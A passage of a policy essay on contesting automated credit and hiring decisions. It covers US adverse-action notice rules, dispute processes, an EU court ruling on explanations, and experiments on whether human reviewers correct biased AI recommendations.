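The right to answer an accusation or a refusal long predates software. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York had to offer welfare recipients a hearing before cutting off their benefits. Bellovin points out in *Contestability* that the Constitution or a statute often requires the government to let people challenge its decisions. Constitutional due process generally does not bind private lenders and employers, so Congress had to create similar rights against them by statute. It passed the Fair Credit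 Reporting Act in the same year as *Goldberg*.

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose a right to contest AI decisions in the United States, modelled on due process, in addition to rules for whole systems, such as audits. To show what this right could look like, they classify existing procedures along two axes. One runs from detailed rules to open standards, and the other from laws that mainly prescribe a procedure to laws that also give people substantive rights.

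The GDPR is close to the open end of the first axis, because Article 22 lets people contest a decision but does not specify how. The Fair Credit Billing Act, which covers disputed credit card charges, is much more detailed. The cardholder has 60 days to object, the card company has at most 90 days to resolve the dispute, and the cardholder can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime. Job applicants rarely have anything like this right to withhold payment, even under Colorado's new rules.

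### Two credit notices

When a lender turns someone down because of her credit report, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles her to the specific principal reasons for the decision. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to tell her about the report and how to challenge it.

The lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to send the first notice. The official interpretation of the rule, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even one with no clear connection to creditworthiness, such as the age of the applicant's car. But it does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

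The second notice must include the credit score the lender used, the range of possible scores, the date of the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, as the Federal Reserve Board (2011) explained when it updated the rules. If recent enquiries about the applicant's credit were a key factor, the notice may list five. The notice must also tell her that she has the right to a free credit report and to dispute mistakes in it.

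The key factors explain the applicant's credit score and the principal reasons explain the refusal, so the two lists can differ. A lender might refuse an applicant with a good score because her income is too low, and income would not be among the key factors. The CFPB therefore warns lenders that disclosing the key factors does not satisfy the duty to give reasons.

Employers, landlords and insurers must also send a notice under the Fair Credit Reporting Act when they turn someone down because of a consumer report, as the CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) notes. They do not have to give reasons. A landlord can reject a tenant and name the agency that supplied the screening report without saying which entry led to the rejection. In consumer credit, lenders must notify applicants even if the information came from another outside source, such as a former employer, according to Consumer Compliance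 Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*.

### How a scorecard produces reasons

A traditional credit scorecard awards points for each factor and adds them up. If a lender required 160 points, to use invented figures, an applicant with 145 would fall short. The lender can link each factor to a stock phrase, known as a reason code, and print the phrases for the factors that lost the applicant the most points.

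| Factor | Applicant's points | Maximum | Below the maximum | Average for applicants who narrowly passed | Below that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit use | 60 | 110 | 50 | 76 | 16 |
| Length of credit history | 40 | 70 | 30 | 48 | 8 |
| Recent applications | 45 | 50 | 5 | 41 | 4 above |
| Total | 145 | 230 | 85 | 165 | 20 |

She lost 50 points on credit use, 30 on the length of her history and five on recent applications, so the first two are the main reasons. The official interpretation of the rule gives two examples of how to measure the shortfall. One compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, as in the table, and the other compares her with all applicants. The interpretation also allows other methods that give substantially similar results.

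Both comparisons in the table give the same two reasons. But if people who narrowly passed had averaged only 38 points for length of history, with more points elsewhere, the applicant would have been above average on that factor. Length of history would then no longer be a reason for refusal, even though she would still be 30 points below the maximum. Even for a simple scorecard, the "principal reasons" depend partly on whom the lender compares her with.

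The notice can still be useful. Suppose she sees "credit use" on it, orders her free report and finds a large balance on a card that belongs to someone else. Once the agency removes it, her points for credit use rise from 60 to 80 and her total rises to 165, which is enough for approval if she reapplies.

### Why complex models are harder to explain

Each factor on a scorecard adds the same number of points whatever the applicant's other answers are. In many machine-learning models, the effect of one factor depends on the others. Suppose a model gives an applicant 700 points if she has high credit use, a short history or neither, but 660 if she has both. The combination lowers her score by 40 points, but it is unclear how much of that is due to each factor.

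If the lender starts from her actual score and removes either problem, the score rises by 40 points, so the two factors seem to account for 80 points. If it starts from an applicant with neither problem and adds one, the score does not change, so neither factor seems to matter. A common method called Shapley values averages each factor's effect over every order in which the lender could add them, which gives each factor (0 + 40) ÷ 2 = 20 points. The two shares add up to the 40 points she lost, but the equal split comes from the method and is not a separate fact about how the model works.

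Drop-one analysis is less reliable when variables overlap, because removing either of two such variables may barely change the score even if the information they share decided the result. Some explanation methods avoid the original model's complexity by fitting a simpler model to similar applicants, but reasons drawn from the simpler model may not explain the original's result. In either case, the lender can print four fluent reasons, and the applicant cannot tell whether they are accurate.

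In 2022 the CFPB told lenders that they must give specific and accurate reasons however complex their algorithms are, and that an opaque model is no excuse for failing to do so. In 2023 it added that lenders could not just tick the nearest item on its sample form, because the listed reasons suffice only if they are specific and are the real principal reasons.

The CFPB withdrew the earlier document, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), on May 12, 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents listed in its *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The withdrawal is not necessarily final, because the bureau planned to keep reviewing the documents, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). Liput's column for mortgage lenders, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting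 Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026), describes a new Circular 2026-03 with much the same message. No official source appears to confirm that this circular exists, and the number may be a mistake for 2022-03.

The withdrawal removed a clear warning to lenders from their regulator, but the duty to give reasons remains because it comes from the statute and Regulation B. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the bureau's 2026 changes to the regulation removed disparate impact and altered the rules on discouraging applicants and on special lending programmes. It does not list any change to the notice rules. Consumer lawyers can also still use the withdrawn documents in court, according to NCLC (2025), a consumer advocacy group. A judge may find the reasoning persuasive even though the bureau no longer stands by it.

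### Advance notice in hiring

Employers that use background reports must notify applicants twice. Before rejecting someone because of a report, the employer must give her a copy and a summary of her rights. It must then wait a reasonable time before taking the adverse action and sending the second notice, as Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) sets out. The Fair Credit Reporting Act does not define a reasonable time, but lawyers often advise waiting five business days.

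The wait between the two notices is meant to let an applicant point out a mistake while the employer can still change its mind. *Worker sues TaskUs over alleged eight-minute background check axe* (Romero, 2026) reports an applicant's claim that the company had made its decision before he knew it was coming. In another case, from July, a worker's report allegedly listed the same charges twice, and she had to leave the same day, according to *Class action accuses HR-Revolution of inaccurate employee background reporting* (Romero, 2026). These are allegations, but they show why the wait matters. An employer that sends both notices within minutes has produced the right documents without giving the applicant time to correct an error.

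An applicant who finds an error can dispute it with the agency that wrote the report. The agency must investigate free of charge, usually within 30 days, though it can take 15 more if she sends further relevant information during the investigation. It must pass the dispute to the source of the information within five business days. It must correct or delete anything inaccurate, incomplete or unverifiable, and send her the results within five business days of finishing. If it sides with the source, she can add a short statement to her file.

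An employer can reject an applicant before these deadlines pass. Suppose an employer sends an applicant her report on Monday, March 1, and she disputes it the next day. The employer could reject her on March 8, after five business days, while the agency has until April 1 to finish. The Act does not require the employer to keep the job open until then. She can ask the agency to send the corrected report to employers that received the old one in the past two years, but by then it may help her only with her next application.

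### Whether disputes correct mistakes

The best-known evidence comes from the Federal Trade Commission's 2012 study of credit-report accuracy. Researchers helped 1,001 people check their reports from the three national credit bureaus. About 26 percent found at least one potentially important error, and 21 percent had at least one report changed after disputing it. Credit scores changed for 13 percent. About 5 percent moved into a better risk category, which could have lowered the interest rate on a car loan.

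Five percent is a small share, but it would come to 10 million people if it held for the roughly 200 million Americans with credit files. The study supports the claim that disputes can fix errors that agencies would otherwise have left in place, but it does not show that notices prompt people to dispute, because the researchers recruited the participants and guided them through their reports. Most people get no such help, and the CFPB estimated in 2012 that fewer than one in five people obtained a copy of their credit report each year. The study also counted changes to reports, not proven errors. Agencies must delete information that a lender fails to verify, so some of the deleted information may have been accurate.

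In 2015 the commission followed up with 121 participants whose disputes had not been fully resolved. About 70 percent still thought some of the information was wrong, and half of those planned to give up their disputes. Some may have been mistaken, but others had probably lost patience with a process that was failing them.

Consumer advocates have long criticised how the bureaus investigate disputes. In its 2009 report *Automated Injustice*, the National Consumer Law Center described how clerks reduced consumers' letters and supporting documents to a two- or three-digit code, such as the one for "not his/hers", and sent it electronically to the lender. The lender often just checked whether its own records matched the credit report. If the mistake began in the lender's records, the two would match, and the bureau would tell the consumer it had verified the debt.

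The bureaus later made it possible to forward documents, and in a 2015 settlement with New York's attorney general they agreed to have trained staff review the documents sent in certain disputes, including those over identity theft. But in January 2022 the CFPB reported that the three bureaus had provided relief for fewer than 2 percent of the complaints it examined from 2021, down from nearly 25 percent in 2019. The bureaus blamed credit-repair companies for flooding them with complaints, which may explain part of the fall. In January 2025 the CFPB sued Experian, alleging that it conducted sham investigations and accepted lenders' answers without proper review.

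The American dispute process has corrected many reports, but it has the weakness that critics find in human review. It gives people a formal right to an investigation but lets the organisation decide how thorough it will be. Supporters of contestability need not defend this, because a person who sends proof that she repaid a debt and gets back an automatic confirmation has not had a meaningful hearing, whatever the error rate.

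### What counts as an explanation in the EU

In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on how much a firm must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer not creditworthy enough. The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result, and the dispute over its answer went through several Austrian authorities before reaching the court.

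The GDPR gives people in this position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court held that the firm must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to produce the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that a firm could tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

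For the applicant with 145 points, such an explanation might be that she would have passed if her card balances had been half as large. This is more useful than the phrase "credit use", which is all an American lender would have to give her. But with a complex model, hundreds of different changes might alter the result, and the firm chooses which ones to mention. She also has to ask for the explanation, whereas an American lender must send its notice without being asked.

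Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it needed to protect its trade secrets. The court held that a firm that makes this claim must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person can see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever trade secrets are involved. This is a sensible compromise because an outsider checks the claim of secrecy, but an applicant may wait a long time for that decision in a dispute over a €10 contract.

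The court tied the explanation to the person's right to contest the decision under Article 22. An explanation is therefore inadequate if she cannot use it to form an objection, even if every word is true.

### Whether an applicant score is a consumer report

A lawsuit against Eightfold AI, whose software ranks candidates for large employers, could give rejected job applicants in the United States some of the same rights. Two applicants sued on January 20, 2026, claiming that the company's 0-to-5 scores for "likelihood of success" are undisclosed consumer reports, according to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026). If the claim is right, applicants should have had the chance to see and correct these reports.

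The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold compiled data from social media and other online sources, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (2026), which lists Microsoft and Chevron among the company's customers. They also allege that the software labelled applicants with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before a person read their applications, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). Their lawyers argue that this amounts to a background check, which has been regulated since 1970.

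In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. It argues that it is not a consumer reporting agency, because it makes software that employers build into their own systems to analyse information applicants provide (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). The case is now in federal court in California, and the judge does not appear to have ruled on the motion.

The Act covers companies that assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports to others, so much depends on where Eightfold's data came from and what it sent to employers. A company that gathers outside information on an applicant and sells a rating of her closely resembles the agencies that worried Congress in 1970. Eightfold has a stronger argument if its software only scored the résumé she sent to that employer. In 2024 the CFPB said the Act can cover algorithmic hiring scores, as Built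 In notes, but it withdrew that guidance in May 2025 with the rest.

A victory would give applicants a copy of the score before a rejection, and many would learn for the first time that a score existed. They could dispute a wrong job title or a missing degree. Disputing the score itself would be much harder, because a prediction that someone is unlikely to succeed is not inaccurate in the way that a false criminal record is. The employer would still not have to give them reasons for its decision.

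Even a right to reasons would help applicants only if the reasons were specific. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that the graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed on Colorado's draft rules, gives an example. An applicant can do nothing if she learns only that an employer considered her "employment information". If she learns that the employer counted four months of relevant experience and wanted twelve, she can argue that the record is wrong or that her other experience should count. Colorado's August draft would also have made employers reveal scores and inferences, such as a guess about an applicant's social class from her address and work history (Colorado Department of Law).

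### Who appeals, and what appeals miss

The main objection to individual appeals is that they put the work on the person harmed. She has to read the notice, recognise the error, gather evidence and keep going if the first answer is no. People with time, money and confidence are more likely to do this, and they may not have the best cases.

Appeals can increase the total number of errors. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine’s decision does you wrong* argues this with the example of wealthy parents who object to their children's deservedly low grades. Suppose a tool rejects 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. Ten of those 100 appeal, and the reviewer corrects eight of the decisions. Another 200 applicants who were rightly rejected also appeal, and the reviewer wrongly reverses 20 of those rejections. The total number of errors rises from 100 to 112. The article concludes that a review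 should examine how the whole tool performs and how its errors fall on different people.

Individual appeals also miss patterns, such as the racial gap in approvals under the bank's Model A. Even if every refused applicant had received a true and specific notice giving time at the current address as a reason, none could have discovered the gap from it. Court remedies are similarly limited because, as Verfassungsblog observes, they generally concern a decision's effect on particular individuals, not on groups or society.

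Kaminski and Urban can accept most of this, since they want the right to contest in addition to system-wide rules. The group-level testing that lenders do can find the disparity in the bank's model, but it cannot reveal that one applicant's file contains a stranger's debt. A more ambitious reply is that individual challenges can expose systemic errors. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* makes this point about government decisions, and in the iTutor employment case, one applicant exposed an age cutoff.

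That reply works only if someone looks at the complaints together. A credit bureau that codes and handles each dispute separately may correct the same lender's mistake 5,000 times without asking why it keeps happening. If a regulator required the bureau to count successful disputes by lender, the individual complaints would also test each lender's records, without anyone having to win an appeal on behalf of everyone else.

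People could also contest a system as a group. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for treating the people a system affects as rights holders and for recognising several forms of a group right to contest AI systems. A union might use such a right to challenge a scheduling tool on behalf of all its members, including those who never noticed a problem or were afraid to complain. The union would need data on all of them, but the notices the law now requires give each person only her own data.

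## Whether reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

The first disagreement is factual and concerns whether people who review a tool's output notice when it is wrong. Critics who expect human review to be a formality predict that reviewers will approve nearly everything. Those who consider human review effective oversight are right only if reviewers catch a fair share of the errors. The case for notice and appeal depends less on the answer, but an appeal does little good if the person who hears it cannot recognise a mistake.

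Automation bias can lead reviewers to defer to the machine, while algorithm aversion can lead them to reject good advice because it came from software. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites a definition under which a good reviewer tells correct advice from incorrect advice and acts on the difference. Few experiments measure this ability directly. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on oversight is either conceptual or relies on artificial checking tasks and proxy measures.

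### An experiment with biased recommendations

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington tested whether people correct a hiring tool that favours one race. They analysed data from 528 participants recruited online. Each participant read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. All four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified and served as an attention check. All the candidates were men, and their names and student organisations signalled their race. The 16 occupations ranged from well-paid, such as nurse practitioner, to poorly paid, such as housekeeper.

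A participant who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one racial group and one from the other. The researchers recorded which group got the majority. Participants did this four times, first without AI and then with three sets of simulated recommendations in random order. One set was unbiased and recommended one candidate from each group. Another was moderately biased, with rates based on how three real language models ranked the résumés. The third was severely biased and recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

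These are the results for the well-paid jobs, as the researchers' statistical model estimates them:

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49% |
| Unbiased | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
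| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants showed almost no racial preference on their own but copied the machine's moderate bias almost exactly. They resisted severe bias only slightly, following it about 90 percent of the time for well-paid jobs and 85 percent for poorly paid ones. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

Participants who said the recommendations were unimportant to them were only partly protected from the tool's bias. Severe bias towards white candidates for well-paid jobs, which matches a common stereotype, shifted their choices by only 4 percent on average, but when the bias ran against the stereotype, their choices shifted by 49 percent. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people discount a bias they recognise and miss one they do not expect.

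Participants also took an implicit-association test, which uses reaction times to measure how readily a person links racial groups with high or low status. Candidates who did not fit the stereotype for a job did up to 13 percent better with the half of participants who took the test before seeing the résumés. The paper presents this as a promising use for bias training, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the effect is not established. Participants' scores on the test did not predict their choices.

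Because the experiment's candidates were equally good, following the tool never meant giving up a better one, and its advice could serve as a tie-breaker. No single choice was a mistake, so the discrimination was visible only in the pattern of choices, and each participant saw the severely biased tool only once. A recruiter who uses the same software for months has more chance to notice. Participants also had no job to lose and no colleagues to answer to, and they couldn't phone candidates with questions. On the other hand, the researchers chose the four-minute limit to match real screening, and a recruiter with a quota may be no more careful. The experiment is good evidence that a quick look at a shortlist will not remove a tool's racial bias. It is much weaker evidence on whether a professional would spot one bad rejection, such as that of the applicant whose foreign degree the software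 failed to recognise.

### Earlier experiments on attention and adjustment

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes two experiments from 2019 that had already given reasons for doubt. In one, advice from an algorithm changed participants' predictions in only 7 percent of cases. In the other, people who received such advice predicted more accurately than people without it, but much less accurately than the algorithm alone.

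Inattention is part of the problem. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 applications each for a software job that required mathematical ability. The applicants' details came from an international survey that had tested their mathematics, so each application had a right answer. Some recruiters worked alone. The others received recommendations from a tool that was right 75, 85 or 100 percent of the time, and they knew roughly how accurate it was.

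Dell'Acqua expected recruiters to make worse decisions with the 85 percent tool than with the 75 percent tool. A simplified example shows why. Suppose a careful check always gives the right answer, but takes effort that the recruiter values at a fifth of a correct decision, so checking is worth 0.80. Following the 75 percent tool is worth only 0.75, so the recruiter does better by checking and gets every decision right. With the 85 percent tool, the recruiter does better by following it, and 15 percent of the decisions are wrong.

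The recruiters behaved somewhat like this. Those with the better tool spent less time on each application, followed the recommendations more often and were less accurate. But the difference in accuracy was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that included recruiters' confidence, not in the count of right and wrong decisions. Recruiters with either tool did better than those with none. Employers therefore have little reason to buy worse software deliberately, though they should expect reviewers to pay less attention as the software improves. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect. They improved on the weaker tool's recommendations, but they also overrode the perfect tool, which could only make their decisions less accurate.

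In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, published on Oxford Law Blogs, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe a 2021 experiment on how people adjust recommendations. They asked 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, to predict from short personal profiles how other people had done in a mathematics test. The students could take advice from a statistical model or from other people, and the researchers made the two kinds of advice almost identical. When students had to accept the advice unchanged, 66 percent of their choices favoured the model. Letting them adjust it raised that share by 7 percentage points.

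The adjustments made the predictions less accurate. Students were also less likely to adjust a recommendation that was far off than one that was nearly right, and when they did adjust a bad one, they tended to change it less. One likely reason is that the students saw only the profile, so a misleading profile would mislead them and the model in the same direction. The students were not recruiters, but the result casts some doubt on laws that treat human review as a safeguard, because the option to intervene made people more willing to use the model without improving its results. It is also consistent with Green's argument that the promise of oversight can encourage the use of flawed tools.

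### Reviewers with preferences of their own

A reviewer who disagrees with a tool may not be correcting it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), from the European Commission's research centre, reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each was shown 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

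Some professionals decided without AI. Others saw grades from a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, or from a "fair" AI, which ignored both. The researchers explained the difference and warned that relying on the generic AI might lead to discrimination. Despite the warning, people followed the generic AI no less than the fair one.

The professionals did not follow either AI closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Yet the generic AI still passed on its bias. The professionals slightly favoured women without AI but discriminated against them with the generic AI. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the bias by nationality. Italians tended to prefer Italians and Germans to prefer Germans, as much with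 AI as without it.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, which seems to contradict the Washington experiment. Differences between the tasks may explain this. The Washington candidates were about equal, so the recommendation was one of the few things that set them apart. The European applicants differed in age, education, income and interview score. Just before choosing, the professionals had written down which of these they cared about, which may have made them stick to their own criteria. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants said they represented their employer's point of view, and they showed no wish to challenge its guidelines.

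### Reviewers at work

Results from a real recruitment platform are more favourable to human review. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 searches for job candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Jobindex's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact about 23 people for each job. Since 2023, software has offered them an optional list of 100 candidates at the start of each search.

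The researchers calculated impact ratios for women, counting a candidate as selected if a recruiter contacted them. They also calculated the ratios as if Jobindex had automatically contacted the software's top recommendations.

| Who chose the candidates | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the software's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the list first | 0.85 |

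Recruiters who used the list chose a group from it with a ratio of 0.79, which was better balanced than the software's own top choices. The candidates they found afterwards through their own searches were more balanced still, at 0.88. The ratio also rose with the attention candidates received, from 0.73 for those these recruiters saw in a list to 0.78 for those whose details they opened and 0.85 for those they contacted.

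These recruiters did not pass on the software's bias in full, whereas the Washington participants came close to doing so. One reason may be that Jobindex hides names, photos and gender, while race was clear from the Washington résumés. The Danish recruiters could therefore neither favour men on sight nor deliberately correct a gender imbalance. They also did much more of the work themselves. They looked at about 106 CVs per job and used the software's list as a starting point, while the Washington participants picked from five résumés with the tool's recommendations already marked. The Danish recruiters also had months to get to know the software, and could see how many of the people they contacted responded well.

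Part of the difference may come from the jobs, because recruiters chose when to use the list. The software's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710 in searches where recruiters used the list and 0.699 across all searches, which implies roughly 0.68 where they didn't. Women were therefore better represented in the searches with the list even before recruiters chose any candidates. This could explain much of the gap between 0.81 and 0.85, but not the larger gap between the recruiters and the software alone.

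The study also measures how balanced the lists of candidates were, rather than mistakes. Jobindex does not learn who got the job, so nobody can tell whether recruiters picked out good candidates whom the software had ranked too low. Kaya and Bogers found that balanced lists drew about as many positive replies as unbalanced ones. Their results show that a biased tool need not produce an equally biased shortlist when professionals do their own searches, but they don't show whether the recruiters noticed anything wrong with the tool.

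In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) report a randomised test in a university admissions office. They built two similarly accurate models that scored applicants from 1 to 10. The models gave different scores to 73 percent of the 19,545 applicants. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, next to each application. When the scores differed, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.4 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

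The officers clearly did not copy the score. But the university admitted only about 4 percent of these applicants, and the score could still have had an effect of one percentage point, which would change an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The experiment does not show whether the officers weighed the score sensibly or hardly looked at it. It also cannot test whether they caught errors, because there is no right answer about who deserves a place.

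Child-welfare hotlines come closer to such a test. Lee and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which hotline workers were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. In a later study of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the gap between the rates at which Black and white children's cases went forward was 20 percent under the algorithm alone, and workers' judgment cut it to 9 percent. Judges in Kentucky, by contrast, overrode the recommended bail terms to impose harsher conditions more often on Black defendants than on comparable white ones. *Man and machine* reports that some judges outperform an algorithm's recommendations, and that additional information helps predict these judges' decisions but not those of judges who do worse.

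The successful reviewers may have used information that the software didn't have. For example, a recruiter might recognise a foreign degree. The Zurich students had only the profile to go on.

Recruiters may have less independent knowledge than they think. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiters who use generative AI. The recruiters said they had the final say, but AI had often helped write the job requirements, set the criteria for judging interviews and summarise what candidates said. If a summary omits an applicant's degree, a recruiter who reads only the summary cannot catch the mistake. The interviews also suggest that recruiters, especially junior ones, are losing the skills they would need to disagree. Only about 3 percent of the people the researchers approached on LinkedIn took part, and the interviews can't show how many decisions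 changed. But they do point to an influence that most experiments leave out by giving participants the original file.

### Why an override rate shows little

How often reviewers overrule the tool doesn't show how well they catch its mistakes, although employers can count it easily. Suppose, in an invented example, that a tool rejects 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly. One reviewer reverses 100 rejections at random, which corrects about 5 of the wrong ones. Another reads the files and reverses 68 rejections, 30 correctly and 38 by mistake.

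| Invented figures | Random reviewer | Careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections corrected | 5 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Sound rejections reversed | 95 of 950 | 38 of 950 |
| Total reversals | 100 | 68 |
| Mistakes left afterwards | 45 + 95 = 140 | 20 + 38 = 58 |

The careful reviewer helps six times as many deserving people as the random reviewer, but has a lower override rate, 6.8 percent against 10 percent. On paper, the random reviewer looks more independent and would supply more of the overrides that Colorado's rules count in an employer's favour. A low override rate is just as ambiguous as a high one, for the same reason that the routine agreement the UK regulator looks for is ambiguous.

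Even with the careful reviewer, the total number of mistakes is higher than the 50 the tool made alone. The review may still be worthwhile, since an unnecessary interview takes an hour of the employer's time, while a wrong rejection may deprive an applicant of a job. But that depends on how often the tool is wrong. The same reviewer reduces the total number of mistakes only if the tool gets more than about 62 of 1,000 rejections wrong. If the tool improves and gets only ten wrong, the reviewer will correct six of them and reverse about 40 sound decisions.

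An override rate alone does not show whether a reviewer is really checking the tool's output. The employer also needs to know how many of the tool's mistakes the reviewer could have caught, and employers rarely find this out in hiring.

### What improves review

Researchers and lawmakers have proposed many ways to make reviewers more effective, but few have been properly tested. One with experimental support is to help reviewers check the tool's advice against the original documents. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tried this on debt-collection cases in Los Angeles in which the debtor had not responded. Before the court rules for the collector, court staff must check that the paperwork meets more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers built an AI assistant that assesses whether a case meets each requirement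 and highlights the passage or table it relied on.

In a randomised trial with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0 percent more accurate and 25.9 percent faster than those without it. The comparison group had no AI, so the trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from the highlighted passages and how much from the advice. The method also suits questions that a document can answer, such as whether a debt is too old to collect, whereas no passage in a résumé proves that someone will be bad at a job. Still, the trial gives some idea of how much accuracy and speed reviewers could lose under Colorado's ban on AI assistance.

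The same project offers some evidence that reviewers need more time. The court's attorneys spend an average of about four minutes on a case file of about 55 pages. Worledge and colleagues had law students audit 188 cases that the court had approved, at about 14 minutes each, and found that 4 percent had defects serious enough that the court should have refused them outright. At Jobindex, too, closer attention was associated with better-balanced lists. But neither study randomly assigned some reviewers more time, so we don't know how much extra time would help.

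There is less evidence for having reviewers make their own judgment before they see the score. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains why this helps researchers. If a recruiter and a tool both reject an applicant, nobody can tell whether the recruiter relied on the tool unless the recruiter recorded an opinion first. An employer could also use such records to count how often its recruiters abandoned a correct first judgment. But none of these hiring experiments tested whether recording an opinion first improves recruiters' later decisions. The Washington participants all did a round without AI first, though with different candidates, and still followed the tool.

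The professionals in the European experiment wanted feedback on whether their decisions had been right and clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Dell'Acqua gave every recruiter feedback during 12 practice applications, which left no comparison group for measuring its effect. At Jobindex, the lists compiled by recruiters who used the software became more balanced over 27 months. Kaya and Bogers suggest this may be because the recruiters learned the software's strengths and weaknesses.

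Slipping files with known errors into the queue would give reviewers feedback and measure how many errors they catch. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases the tool is known to have got wrong, and making sure that overriding it does not hurt their careers. The advice is sensible but does not come from a trial. The employer also needs to plant a fairly large number of errors. If a recruiter catches 12 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 percent. If the recruiter catches 120 of 200, the range narrows to 53 to 67 percent. The planted errors must also be about as hard to spot as real ones, or the recruiter could score well and still miss real errors such as the foreign degree.

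Nobody appears to have tested whether seeded cases make recruiters more careful with the rest of their files. A large employer could find out by planting errors in the queues of half its recruiters, chosen at random, and then having experts recheck a sample of everyone's ordinary decisions.

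## Whether courts and regulators can tell real review from nominal review

The second disagreement is about enforcement. Critics expect most employers to choose nominal review because it is cheap. But if courts and regulators can recognise nominal review and make it expensive, employers have a reason to pay for real review, and better enforcement could fix much of the problem. Recognising it is difficult because nobody can observe afterwards whether a recruiter was attentive, so an outsider has to infer this from the evidence the recruiter left behind.

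### Uber's staff in Kraków

Four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud sued the company in Amsterdam. They argued that software had in effect dismissed them, in breach of Article 22 of the GDPR. Uber replied that its software only flagged possible fraud. The company said that staff on a specialist risk team in Kraków, Poland, then investigated, and that two of them had to agree before it closed an account.

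In 2021, the Amsterdam District Court relied on Uber's explanation to find that there had been "meaningful human intervention", according to the law firm De Clercq's summary of the ruling.

On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that result for three of the four drivers. It found that Uber had failed to show that the Kraków team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act", though it did not find that the team was fictitious. The court had no examples or figures of the team speaking to a driver after a temporary block and then deciding whether to make it permanent, according to the case summary in WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Uber had also left the reviewers' qualifications unclear, according to an account from the drivers' side in the AI Incident Database.

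The fourth driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and nobody disputed that. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that the interview was enough to persuade the court that real human intervention was plausible. An interview doesn't prove that anyone weighed the answers, but it is harder to fake than a signature because the driver was there and could have contradicted Uber's account.

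### Who had to prove what

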